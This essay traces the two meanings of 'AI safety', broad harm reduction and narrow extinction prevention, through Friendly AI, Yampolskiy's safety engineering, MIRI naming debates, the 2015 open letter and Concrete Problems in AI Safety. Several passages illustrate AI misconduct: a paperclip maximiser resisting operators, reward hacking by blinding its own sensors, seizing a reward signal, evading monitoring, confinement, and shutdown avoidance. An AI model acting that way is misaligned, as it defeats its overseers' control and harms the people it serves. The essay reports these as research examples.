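# "AI safety" as a name for preventing human extinction, and the dispute over what else it covers

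## Two meanings of "AI safety"

AI safety is a field of research and policy that deals with the harm artificial intelligence (AI) can do. That harm includes crashes by AI-driven cars, yet some people who work in the field say that self-driving car navigation "is not really AI safety", as the mathematician and AI researcher Andrew Critch recalled in a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*.

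In its broad sense, "AI safety" means preventing or reducing harm of any size from AI systems, including car crashes. In its narrow sense, it means preventing human extinction, or a comparable catastrophe, caused by AI. The broad sense is close to what engineers mean by safety, while the narrow sense draws on a separate philosophical literature on "existential risk".

### Safety in engineering

Safety engineering is the discipline of identifying hazards in engineered systems and reducing the risk of harm to an acceptable level. Under the dominant definition in industry, a system is safe if it is free from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Fearnley and Habli (2025) use this definition as their baseline in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, but note that safety scientists have others.

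ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide by two international standards bodies for people who draft standards, builds its definition of safety from several smaller ones. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how exposed people are to the hazard, how often something goes wrong, and whether they can avoid the harm when it does. Tolerable risk is the level of risk that a society accepts in a given context, given its current values. Safety is "freedom from risk which is not tolerable".

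A system that is safe in the engineer's sense can therefore still cause accidents. Suppose a city accepts up to one injury crash for every two million miles that driverless taxis travel, and one company's fleet has one every five million miles. If the fleet drives 100 million miles a year, it will have 20 injury crashes, fewer than the 50 the city would accept, so it counts as safe. If the city later lowers its limit to one crash every ten million miles, the same fleet becomes unsafe without driving any differently.

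Severity matters as much as frequency. Suppose the taxis' doors pinch 200 passengers a year, each of whom loses half a day's work. A brake failure kills one passenger every ten years, which the company counts as 6,000 lost working days. A common way to measure risk is to multiply likelihood by severity. By that measure, the doors account for 100 lost days a year and the brakes for 600, so the brakes are the larger risk even though they almost never fail.

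In the first edition of its guide, ISO/IEC wrote that there "can be no absolute safety". In the 2014 edition, it warned that the general public often misunderstands "safe" to mean protected from all hazards. It therefore advised drafters to name the objective wherever they could, writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet" and "slip resistant floor-covering" instead of "safe floor-covering".

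Two standards that matter for AI-driven cars build on this way of thinking. IEC 61508 applies to electrical, electronic and programmable systems used to reduce risk, such as railway signals and anti-lock brakes. In a basic guide to the standard, IEC (2004) gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. A hazard analysis establishes that once a worker lifts the cover by 5 mm, the motor must lose power and a brake must stop the blade within one second. A risk assessment then determines how dependable this response must be, based on how bad the injury could be (an amputated hand, or only a bruise) and how often workers lift the cover. The standard has four levels of dependability, and the example assumes level 2. Even level 4, the highest, makes a dangerous failure less likely but doesn't rule it out.

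ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018) describes the ISO 26262 series as the adaptation of IEC 61508 to electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, with its own four grades, A to D, and the aim of avoiding "unreasonable" residual risk. Both standards share the general structure of the definition but count fewer kinds of harm. IEC counts damage to property or the environment only when it leads to people getting hurt. ISO 26262 limits harm to physical injury or damage to people's health, according to a Korean glossary of its terms, *ISO 26262 용어*. A crash that injures a passenger counts as harm under all of these definitions, so anyone who learned the word "safety" from engineers would find it odd to hear that preventing such a crash isn't safety.

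### Existential risk

The narrow sense needs a different piece of vocabulary. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in a paper that sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. An "endurable" risk is one from which its victims can recover or with which they can cope. A "terminal" one kills them or cripples their prospects for good. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, gave these examples:

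| Who is at risk | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| One person | Car is stolen | Fatal car crash |
| A country or group | Recession | Genocide |
| All of humanity | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

A fatal car crash and an existential catastrophe are both terminal, but they differ in the number of people at risk. Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens either to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

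The second half of that definition extends existential risk beyond extinction. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) divides existential risk into four classes, and humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity in only one of them. In the second, humanity survives but never reaches maturity. In the third, it reaches maturity in a hopelessly flawed way. In the fourth, it reaches maturity in good order but later ruins its prospects.

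Critch told the Future of Life Institute that existential risk, as Critch uses the term, "always" means a risk to the existence of the human species, "for simplicity sake". Critch's reasons are that people argue much more about which outcomes are as bad as extinction than about what extinction is, and that computer scientists have little patience with vague terms. Critch proposed calling the broader group of very large risks "societal scale" risks, so that people could work together against them without first agreeing on whether each was worse than extinction.

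A totalitarian regime that ruled the world forever would be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's wide sense if it permanently prevented most of what humanity could have become, but not in the extinction-only sense, because humans would go on living under it. The loss has to be permanent. Bostrom classed a "Nazi-style Reich lasting for a decade" as horrible but endurable, since humanity could eventually recover. The wide usage is common among people who work on AI risk. *Existential risk*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety researchers, gives human extinction and permanent global totalitarianism as its two examples.

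The human species could also end without a catastrophe in Bostrom's sense. Bostrom used "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, whatever its biology. If people gradually altered themselves until they were no longer *Homo sapiens*, he would not necessarily see a catastrophe, and might see a great good. The extinction-only sense, taken literally, would count this as the end of the human species. Critch conceded that there is some debate here, for instance about people who become "uploads", minds that run on computers. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so a usable definition has to specify premature extinction.

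One argument for giving such risks their own field uses the same multiplication as the taxi brakes. Suppose that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. If each person lives about a hundred years, there is room for at least 10¹⁶ future lives. Cutting the chance of an existential catastrophe by a millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) would then save a hundred million lives in expectation. Bostrom reached this result by assuming that the value of lives adds up and that a life counts the same whenever it takes place, even if the person does not exist yet. Readers who give no weight to people who may never be born will not accept the figure, but they can still think extinction the worst of all harms because it would kill everyone now alive.

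Another argument is that people can't learn from extinction by trial and error. Bostrom listed car accidents among the hazards that people have learned to manage this way, since they have happened many times. A city can tighten its limit on taxis after a bad year, but nobody would be left to change the rules after an extinction, and some of the usual methods for deciding what is tolerable fail. Together, the two arguments explain why some researchers wanted a separate name for their work, though neither shows that preventing crashes isn't safety work.

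### The broad and narrow senses

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) define the broad sense precisely in *What Is AI Safety?* and call it the Safety Conception. On their definition, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. This is broader than the engineering definition because it counts harms that engineers have not traditionally included, such as biased decisions and loss of privacy, and covers philosophy and policy work that uses no engineering methods. It excludes research that does not aim to reduce harm, which can be true of work on whether an AI system has legitimate authority over people or on how technology could improve political representation.

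They call the rival idea the Catastrophic Conception, on which AI safety deals exclusively or primarily with catastrophic harm from future AI systems. The difference between "exclusively" and "primarily" matters because a researcher can hold that AI safety covers all harm and still think extinction deserves most of the effort. That researcher uses the broad sense and has a strong view about priorities. The narrow sense, strictly speaking, excludes smaller harms altogether.

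Any project that counts as AI safety in the narrow sense also counts in the broad sense, because extinction is a harm, so the two senses can coexist for years without anybody noticing. When someone who studies extinction risk says "I work on AI safety", the statement is true in both senses, and a listener cannot tell which one the speaker means. The difference becomes clear when somebody says what AI safety does not include. For example, denying that car navigation belongs to the field makes sense only if the speaker is using the narrow sense.

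### Manifest and operative concepts

People may also define a word in one way and use it in another. Philosophers distinguish the manifest concept, which people think they are following and usually give when asked for a definition, from the operative concept, which determines how they actually apply the word.

Haslanger (2005), in *What Are We Talking About?*, illustrated the distinction with lateness at school. In her son's school district, any pupil who arrived after the 8:25 bell was "tardy". One morning, when the family was running late, her son explained that nobody was ever tardy on a Wednesday. His teacher did not hand in the attendance sheet on Wednesdays until after the first period, and marked as present anyone who had arrived by then. The manifest concept of tardiness was arrival after 8:25, but the operative concept in that classroom on Wednesdays was arrival after the teacher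 had handed in the sheet.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini apply the distinction between manifest and operative concepts to AI safety. They argue that the manifest concept among AI safety researchers is something like the broad sense, which many of them would probably accept if asked. In practice, they say, the same community often treats work on bias, misinformation or privacy as marginal to AI safety or outside it, which points to a narrower operative concept.

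Testing such a claim requires published definitions, which show the manifest concept, and evidence of conduct, from which the operative one can be inferred. That evidence includes which projects get funding under the name, which papers a conference accepts, and which examples people dismiss. The two concepts can differ without bad faith, since people are often poor at stating the rules they follow. A difference also doesn't settle which concept is the right one. Haslanger declined to say that either the district's rule or the classroom's was what "tardy" really meant, and treated which rule a school ought to have as a separate question.

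### Euphemism, umbrella term and shorthand

Critch told the Future of Life Institute that people who cared about extinction had used "AI safety" as a "euphemism". This is a claim about their motive, and it is easy to confuse with two explanations of the narrow use that are more innocent.

A euphemism is a mild expression that a speaker chooses because the plain one would upset, embarrass or put off the listener. "She passed away" means the same as "she died". An umbrella term covers a whole family of things, as "vehicle" covers cars, buses and bicycles. A designer of bus brakes who says she works on vehicle safety isn't softening anything, and would readily agree that vehicle safety includes bicycle brakes too. Shorthand is a short form of a longer expression that speaker and listener both know. A nurse who asks for a patient's "pressure" means blood pressure, and will say "blood pressure"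 if a visitor looks puzzled.

A word can be used in more than one of these ways. "Substance" is an umbrella term in chemistry and a euphemism in "he has a substance problem". "AI safety" can also be used both ways, because its broad sense includes preventing extinction. A researcher who uses the phrase only for extinction work may be naming the broader field that work belongs to, abbreviating among colleagues, or avoiding the word "extinction" around people who would find it absurd.

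Someone who means "AI safety" as an umbrella term will accept the self-driving car as an example. Someone who is using it as shorthand will supply the longer phrase when asked, and that phrase should turn up elsewhere in the same circle. A euphemism is harder to establish, since the evidence must show that the speaker avoided the plain words because of how they would sound. The best evidence would be a person who spoke of extinction in private and of safety in public, or who later admitted choosing the phrase for that reason. Critch did offer a motive, saying that before about 2018 it was hard to talk about bad outcomes of any kind in computer science. Critch was not sure that the choice had been a mistake. Critch was close to the events, but this is one person's recollection, from an interview in which Critch was arguing for a different name.

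## From "Friendly AI" to "AI safety", 2000 to 2017

Eliezer Yudkowsky coined "Friendly AI", the first established name for work on preventing an AI catastrophe. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The institute first aimed to build a safe advanced AI itself. It later turned to the dangers of anybody building one, according to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field by Burden and colleagues (2023).

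### Friendly AI

A Friendly AI is a superintelligence (an AI much smarter than the best human minds) that benefits humanity. The capital F marks a technical term. According to the Alignment Forum's entry on Friendly AI, it doesn't have to be personable or even conscious.

An "Unfriendly AI" could cause human extinction without hating anyone. Burden and colleagues retell Bostrom's example of a superintelligence asked to make as many paperclips as possible. The system could make more of them by turning the whole Earth, including people, into a paperclip factory, and humanity would die out as a side effect. It would also have a reason to stop its operators from interfering, because interference would mean fewer paperclips.

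Yudkowsky thought the first AI able to improve itself might quickly gain almost absolute physical power over the world, and that everything would then depend on how it chose to use that power. His early proposal was an AI whose main goal was to become more Friendly, and which would correct its idea of Friendliness as it gained experience. He later suggested "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", in which the AI would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, wherever those wants agreed. Burden and colleagues point out that he left open how much agreement would be enough.

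The name "Friendly AI" was ambiguous as well as odd. An early version of the Alignment Forum's entry gave it two meanings. The general meaning was any artificial general intelligence (AGI) that was good for humanity, where AGI is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. The specific meaning was the only kind of design that Yudkowsky thought likely to be good for humanity. Researchers who shared Yudkowsky's worry but not his proposals had no obvious name for the subject.

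### Safety engineering in place of machine ethics

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, took a name from engineering instead. He presented his paper at a conference in Thessaloniki in October 2011, and it appeared in print as *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering* (Yampolskiy, 2013). The paper criticized "machine ethics", the attempt to give machines moral principles for making decisions.

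Yampolskiy objected to machine ethics because people disagree about morality, so no single code, whether Kantian, utilitarian or religious, would satisfy everyone. He also argued that a machine that matched human moral behaviour perfectly would sometimes behave immorally, as humans do. He wanted machines that were "inherently safe and law abiding", and proposed a new field, "AI Safety Engineering", to work on them. In an interview with MIRI, he described machine ethics as an attempt to build an artificial ethicist, and said he was particularly concerned about machines making "live or die" decisions.

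Much of the work Yampolskiy had in mind was about confinement, or keeping an AI in a sealed environment where it can't send out information without permission. People would still want to use such an AI, so he suggested asking it only "safe questions", which a human could answer without its help. For example, a scientist might have two possible cures for cancer, each of which would take three years to test, and no idea which is more promising. The scientist could ask the AI which to test first. The answer is a single bit, which leaves little room for a hidden message, and bad advice would only delay the cure by three years.

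The field's harder "grand challenge" was to design safety mechanisms that would survive in every generation of an AI that could design its own successor. There might be thousands of generations, all designed without human help. Ideally, each would produce a proof of its own safety that people could check.

This is a much stricter standard than the tolerable risk ordinary safety engineers aim for. Yampolskiy wanted proof because he thought a single bug in a self-improving system would violate every guarantee.

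He also warned that AGI could make humankind "unnecessary and so subject to extinction", and wrote that review boards should be able to restrict or ban research that might lead to AGI. He exempted software that does one limited job, such as sorting mail or checking spelling, because he thought it posed no existential risk.

*Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), which Yampolskiy wrote with Joshua Fox, a research associate of the Singularity Institute, expanded the argument and changed part of it. Yampolskiy's original paper had approvingly quoted the economist Robin Hanson's view that people should care whether robots obey the law, not whether they have the right values. Yampolskiy and Fox rejected this view for superintelligent machines, and wrote that "the risk from superintelligent machines is extinction, not domination". They argued that laws work on people because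 people fear punishment and need each other's cooperation. A machine far more powerful than humans could evade monitoring and resist punishment, and would need nothing that humans could offer, so it would have to want what is good for people from the start. They called this Friendliness, Yudkowsky's word for a similar idea.

The words "safety" and "extinction" appear together in these two papers, so Yampolskiy and Fox weren't using "safety" there to avoid mentioning the end of humanity.

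### Who coined "AI safety"

The Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, gave Yampolskiy its Guardian Award in 2025. In its announcement, *2025 Guardian Award Winner coined the term "AI safety"*, it credits him with coining the term in the 2011 paper.

The paper supports a smaller claim, that Yampolskiy introduced "AI Safety Engineering" as the name of a new field. But he used the shorter phrase as if readers already knew it. He wrote of "a common theme in AI safety research", which he traced to a 1986 book by the engineer Eric Drexler. He also said that "the topic of AI safety" had slowly begun to appear in mainstream publications, perhaps because of advocacy by groups such as the Singularity Institute. These uses suggest that he did not coin "AI safety".

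The concern was older too. In 1994 the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni warned that society would reject autonomous agents "unless we have some credible means of making them safe". Yampolskiy himself cited work from 1998 on keeping software agents well behaved. Around the time of his conference paper, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2011 draft) discussed how to ensure that AI "operates safely" as it approaches human intelligence. These sources don't show who first used the phrase "AI safety", and several people may have come up with it independently because it is an obvious name. It is doubtful that Yampolskiy coined it, though the credit he receives for "AI safety engineering" is sound.

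### The search for a better name

By 2014, MIRI's own leadership was looking for a replacement for "Friendly AI". Luke Muehlhauser, who was then its executive director, went through the candidates in a blog post, *Some alternatives to "Friendly AI"* (2014). He judged each one mainly by how people would react to it:

| Name | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly AI | Already established | Sounds whimsical, as if MIRI were building C-3PO, the robot from *Star Wars* |
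| Safe AGI or AGI safety | Easy to understand; people like being safe | Researchers may reply that it is impossible |
| High-assurance AGI | Matches the term for critical software such as autopilots | Even harder to believe in than "safe AGI" |
| AGI control or superintelligence control | Suggests containment, which sounds feasible | Sounds like enslaving conscious machines |
| Ethical AGI | None given | Sounds too philosophical, and seems to assume objective moral truths |
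| Beneficial AGI | Better than "ethical AGI" | Sounds like cranks writing about niceness without any mathematics |

Another problem with "AGI safety", according to a friend of Muehlhauser's, was that AI researchers might take it as an accusation that their own work was unsafe. Muehlhauser had never come across that reaction, and researchers already spoke of "software system safety" and "safe reinforcement learning" without offending anyone. He also observed that governments like to say they fund initiatives to keep the public safe. "AGI safety" was his "least-disliked" option, though he wished he knew of better ones.

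The longest objection in the comments was evidently Yudkowsky's, since Muehlhauser's reply treats the commenter as the person who had picked "Friendly AI". He argued that "safe AI" suggested an ordinary AI with a safety module attached, whereas almost any self-improving AI would be deadly unless its designers built it from the ground up to share human values. He also said that MIRI's supporters, mostly technology enthusiasts, had watched campaigners use "safety" against nuclear power and genetically modified food, and would hear the word as a demand to spend unlimited money on tiny risks. He thought that a good name should "not sound like anything", and that failing this, "high-assurance AI" was at least closer to the truth.

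Muehlhauser answered that word order made a difference. The security expert Bruce Schneier might never endorse "secure computing", he argued, but was happy to work in "computer security", which implies only some degree of security. Muehlhauser also thought Yudkowsky had the wrong audience in mind, because MIRI's bottleneck was attracting brilliant researchers, and a "whimsical home-brewed term" put them off. Another commenter, whom Muehlhauser called Toby, discussed the risks of AGI with parts of the British government and could never say "Friendly AI" there without undermining his own points.

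Muehlhauser then added that "AI safety" could replace "AGI safety" when he didn't mind being less specific and the audience didn't know what "AGI" meant. The shorter name can also cover self-driving cars, which "AGI safety" excludes because no self-driving car is an AGI. Muehlhauser was not, however, proposing to work on cars.

Muehlhauser chose the name for its effect on listeners, but this doesn't show that "AI safety" was a euphemism. He wanted to replace "Friendly AI" because it sounded silly, and it didn't mention extinction any more than "AGI safety" did. Nobody in the discussion proposed giving up a plain name for a softer one, though one commenter did suggest "Human Extinction-free AI", with a smiley. Muehlhauser also meant to explain the rest once he had people's attention. He compared "AGI safety" to the first rung of a ladder, with the explanation of why the problem was so hard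 coming further up. In the same year, MIRI (2014) was using "AI safety engineering" for its own research and explaining that the systems it had in mind were AGIs.

### The 2015 open letter

On 11 January 2015, the Future of Life Institute released an open letter on AI research. The letter followed a private conference that the institute had organised with funding from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015). The release date comes from an announcement by Galef (2015), *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, because the letter's web page now gives a date in October.

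The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and to gain its benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls". It summed up the aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter doesn't use the phrase "AI safety" or mention extinction. Almost anyone could agree with its aim, and a wide range of people signed, including Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Muehlhauser and Yampolskiy; Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three leading researchers in machine learning; and Etzioni, who had written in 1994 about making agents safe.

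CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* introduced the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter, as an organisation that works to mitigate existential risks. It described the letter as a response to concerns about AI "developing beyond human control".

A notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), shows how insiders were already using the phrase "AI safety". It divides the signatories into "AI scientists" and "AI safety researchers", and the three people it names as safety researchers, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser, were all known for their work on superintelligence. This looks like the narrow sense, but it is more likely shorthand than a euphemism, because the organisation that published the notice had "existential risk" in its name.

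The research agenda behind the letter covered much more than the letter did. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, divided it into short-term and long-term priorities, and put self-driving cars in the short-term part and superintelligence in the long-term one. The short-term part also took in unemployment, privacy and autonomous weapons. For the technical work, they used the same four headings in both parts:

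| Heading | Short-term example | Long-term example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification ("Did I build the system right?") | Proving that a self-driving car meets its specification | Proving the same of a system that modifies itself |
| Validity ("Did I build the right system?") | A robot vacuum that dumps its dirt so it can clean it up again | A very capable AI that takes control of its own reward signal |
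| Security | Keeping out hackers | Containing an AI that might itself do harm |
| Control ("Can I fix it?") | Handing a car back to its human driver | Shutting down an AI that has reason to avoid being shut down |

The vacuum cleaner example shows how the two columns connect. The designer tells the vacuum cleaner to clean up as much dirt as possible, so it empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the dirt again. The designer should have asked for a clean floor. An advanced AI that seized control of its reward signal would exploit the same sort of gap between what its designers asked for and what they wanted, with far worse consequences.

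Russell and colleagues discussed the long-term risks openly. They quoted a Stanford project's question about whether superintelligences might one day "threaten humanity", and reported that an earlier panel of AI researchers had been sceptical about runaway self-improvement. They argued that a "non-negligible" probability of superhuman AI was enough to justify some research, just as people insure their homes without expecting a fire.

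"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" (2015) ends by rejecting the label "anti-AI", which critics had applied to its agenda and the concerns behind it. Even Stuart Russell, who co-wrote both the paper and the standard AI textbook, evidently met with disapproval for raising the subject.

### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

The next year, "AI safety" appeared in the title of a paper from inside the machine learning industry, by Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) at Google Brain (Google's AI research group), OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was about accidents, meaning unintended harm that an AI system causes in real use because its designers built it badly. It noted in passing that people often called reducing the risk of accidents "AI safety" in public discussions.

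By this definition, an accident can be anything from a scratched table to the end of the world, so long as nobody intended it and poor design caused it. A crash caused by a fault in a self-driving car's software would qualify. The paper also listed the verification of an aircraft collision avoidance system among work "broadly related to the topic of AI safety".

The definition is also narrower than the broad sense because it covers only accidents, not the deliberate use of AI to hurt people. Amodei and colleagues included such abuse, along with privacy and fairness, in a short list of "related problems in safety".

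They illustrated their five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

- **Side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- **Reward hacking.** The robot earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight.** The robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep stray phones, and it can't ask a human about every object.
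- **Safe exploration.** The robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but shouldn't try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- **Distribution shift.** The robot learned to clean in an office, and the same methods might be dangerous in a factory. Distribution shift is any such change between the conditions a system was trained in and those it meets in use.

A robot that breaks a vase can illustrate the general problem of side effects. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for carrying a box across a room and loses 1 point for each second it takes. The direct route takes four seconds and breaks a vase, while going around the vase takes five. The robot scores 6 points on the direct route and 5 on the longer one, so it breaks the vase. Its designer can fix this by taking off 3 points for a broken vase. But the room also contains walls, sockets and laptops, and nobody can list everything a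 robot shouldn't damage.

A more general fix would be to penalise any change to the room. The designer could subtract points in proportion to the distance, *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀), between the room's current state, *s*ᵢ, and its starting state, *s*₀. Amodei and colleagues called this "very naive", because the robot would then resist changes it had not caused, and might stop a person from moving a chair. It would be better to compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but "doing nothing" is hard to define. A robot that suddenly stops while holding a heavy box may drop it on someone.

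They also considered penalising a robot for having too much influence over its surroundings. One existing measure counts, in bits, how many distinguishable effects an agent's actions could have. A button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as only one bit, because the agent can either press it or not. The measure reflects how precisely an agent can control its surroundings, but not how much damage it can do.

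The broken vase and the paperclip factory have the same cause. The designer rewards a system for one thing and says nothing about everything else, so the system treats everything else as worthless. Yampolskiy and Fox had warned that badly designed machines would destroy humanity "as a side effect", the same phrase that Amodei and colleagues used for the vase. Someone who believed that extinction could happen this way could therefore work sincerely on the vase problem.

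Amodei and colleagues wrote that public discussion of accidents had mostly been about "extreme scenarios", such as superintelligent agents with the wrong objectives. They chose small examples because they thought that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", and that invoking them could make the discussion speculative and imprecise. They expected their approach to be useful against many risks, "both short- and long-term". In their conclusion, they called small accidents a "very concrete threat" and larger ones "more difficult to gauge", but thought it prudent to prepare for both.

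### Critch's reading test

In the 2020 interview with the Future of Life Institute, Critch proposed "a fun exercise" of reading *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* while pretending to find existential risk ridiculous, to see whether the paper still makes sense. Critch said it "reads perfectly".

Nearly all of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" would be useful to a reader who doubts that AI could cause human extinction. This includes all five problems and the experiments that Amodei and colleagues suggested. One experiment was to train a speech recogniser that detects when its transcription is likely to be wrong, for example because the speaker has an unfamiliar accent. Any company that sells speech recognisers would want that. The sceptical reader would skip a paragraph about the "futurist community", which covers Bostrom's and MIRI's work, and would agree with the paper's point about the drawbacks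 of discussing extreme scenarios.

The sceptic would lose part of the reason for urgency. Amodei and colleagues admitted that designers could handle many existing safety problems with "ad hoc fixes", such as the points for the vase. They wanted general solutions because AI systems were becoming more autonomous and powerful. A reader who expects AI to remain limited to tasks like cleaning offices could reasonably decide that ad hoc fixes are enough.

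Yampolskiy and Fox's paper fails the test on almost every page. The short-term half of Russell and colleagues' agenda passes, and most of the long-term half fails. A MIRI research agenda from the same period, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, does surprisingly well. Critch thought a reader could take an excerpt from any page and pretend it was about domestic robots or the Netflix challenge, a contest to improve film recommendations.

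Passing the test doesn't prove that a paper is hiding something, because the technical problem may be the same at every scale. Many pages of the MIRI agenda would suit a sceptic, but the agenda has "Superintelligence" in its title, so it can't have been meant to disguise its subject. Critch described this quality in the agenda as "a good property", not a criticism. Critch took the same quality in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as a sign of an approach that people could accept whether or not they cared about existential risk.

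### Two recollections of why the phrase caught on

Critch explained the euphemism by saying that computer scientists didn't like to discuss how their work could go wrong. They had been describing its benefits in grant applications for fifty years, and expected to lose the grant if they mentioned harm. As evidence, Critch read out a 2018 statement from a group within the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society. The group wrote that the field normally viewed its own research through "rose colored glasses", and urged reviewers to insist that authors discuss negative effects as well. By 2020, NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, required authors to do so. Researchers would have found it much more awkward to bring up extinction than to admit that an algorithm might be racially biased.

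This account of the mood is believable, and it fits the "anti-AI" label that Russell and colleagues complained about. But Critch's dates are loose. Critch placed the emergence of "AI safety as a concept" in 2015 and 2016, and credited Amodei and the "robust and beneficial" agenda with making it normal to talk about safety, but also said that this had been hard to do before 2018. Both claims could be true if safety problems were the only bad outcomes that researchers could politely mention, but Critch didn't say so.

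David Krueger, who wrote the 2020 paper on existential safety with Critch, remembers it differently. In the essay *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, Krueger places the adoption of "AI safety" around 2015 and sees it as an effort to "legitimize" the concern about extinction by broadening it to include things like "making self-driving cars not crash". Krueger gives *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as an example. The essay probably dates from 2026, since it looks back about five years to a 2021 doctoral thesis.

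In Critch's account, people kept working on extinction but used a broader word for it, while in Krueger's they broadened the subject itself to include car crashes. If Critch is right, insiders talking among themselves should still use "safety" to mean preventing extinction, whereas if Krueger is right, they should readily accept a car engineer as a colleague.

Krueger considers the broadening a partial success. When Krueger became a research director at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the other research director, Yarin Gal, accepted the title of AI safety researcher but not that of AI existential safety researcher. Yet the narrow use survived the broadening. In a 2021 thesis, Krueger had written that "AI safety" was until recently the most common term for technical work on reducing existential risk from AI.

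Critch and Krueger agree that people chose the phrase for strategic reasons, but their accounts aren't independent. The two were co-authors, and by the time they gave these accounts, both had been promoting "existential safety" as a better term. Both were well placed to know, since Critch had been a research fellow at MIRI, and Amodei and colleagues thanked Krueger for detailed feedback on their paper. But neither wrote that paper, and each was describing other people's motives years later.

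The documents of the time support Krueger's claim about legitimacy better than Critch's claim about euphemism. Muehlhauser wanted a name that serious researchers wouldn't laugh at, and Toby wanted one he could use with officials. Neither wrote about concealing the danger. Amodei and colleagues mentioned superintelligence before steering readers away from it, and they gave their reasons for doing so. They also wrote that public discussion of accidents had concentrated on extreme scenarios, and that the public name for the subject was "AI safety". If so, the phrase can't have hidden much from anyone who had followed the debate.

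It is less clear that anyone broadened the subject on purpose. The people Russell and colleagues thanked for feedback included both Muehlhauser and established AI researchers such as Eric Horvitz and Tom Dietterich. Dewey, a co-author, studied superintelligence at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. An agenda that all of them could support was bound to include both self-driving cars and superintelligence, whether or not anyone meant the cars to make superintelligence respectable.

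There is also good evidence that many of these people saw one continuous problem. Russell and colleagues introduced their long-term work on verification as "reprising the themes of short-term research". When defending the term "AGI safety" to Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser compared an AGI to the safety-critical systems that engineers already build from the ground up, because most designs for those systems also go wrong in some situation. He had no need to soften his view for Yudkowsky, who had written about the dangers of superintelligence for over a decade.

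A researcher can sincerely believe that a robot breaking a vase and human extinction are the same problem, and still choose to talk about the vase because colleagues will listen. Amodei and colleagues recommended roughly this approach. Some people may have gone further and said "safety" to avoid saying "extinction", but the evidence for this is Critch's recollection.

Neither sincere belief nor strategy explains why the remark excluded self-driving cars. A researcher who saw AI safety as one continuous problem would have counted a car crash as a small instance of it, and one who wanted the respectability of ordinary safety work had good reason to include cars.

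## Why self-driving cars were left out

The evidence that people said self-driving car navigation "is not really AI safety" is Critch's own account. He told the Future of Life Institute in 2020 that he had heard the remark "many times by different people", but he didn't name them or say when or where they said it. The remark also supported his case for a new term. In his favour, he had worked among the people he was describing, and they could have contradicted him.

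Critch's interviewer, Lucas Perry, agreed that people said "I work on AI safety" when they meant existential risk from AI, but he didn't report hearing anyone exclude self-driving cars. First-hand examples in print are hard to find, perhaps because people seldom publish lists of what their field leaves out. Critch's testimony is good evidence that some people made the remark, but we can't infer much from it about how many agreed.

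Much of the work on "navigation" is about getting a car to its destination at all, and on a charitable reading, the speaker might have meant only that this work isn't safety research. But Critch understood the remark to be about crashes. He asked what AI safety could be "if cars driven by AI, not crashing, doesn't count".

Someone who says it about crashes could mean any of these things:

- A car crash isn't a safety matter.
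- People in the speaker's community don't work on car crashes.
- Car companies will prevent crashes anyway, so the problem doesn't need more researchers.
- Methods that keep a car on the road won't work for AI systems far more capable than a car.

It is hard to believe that anyone meant the first claim, that an injury in a crash is not harm. ISO 26262 and everyday usage both count it as harm. The other claims are more plausible, but they are about who does the work, whether it needs more people, and how useful its results are elsewhere. Even if they are all true, car crashes are still a matter of AI safety in the broad sense.

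### Who works on driving safety

Driving safety in the United States is mostly the responsibility of bodies that existed before driverless cars. In 2021, the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began requiring companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, according to Claims Journal (2026). NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab just one day after the car launched in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

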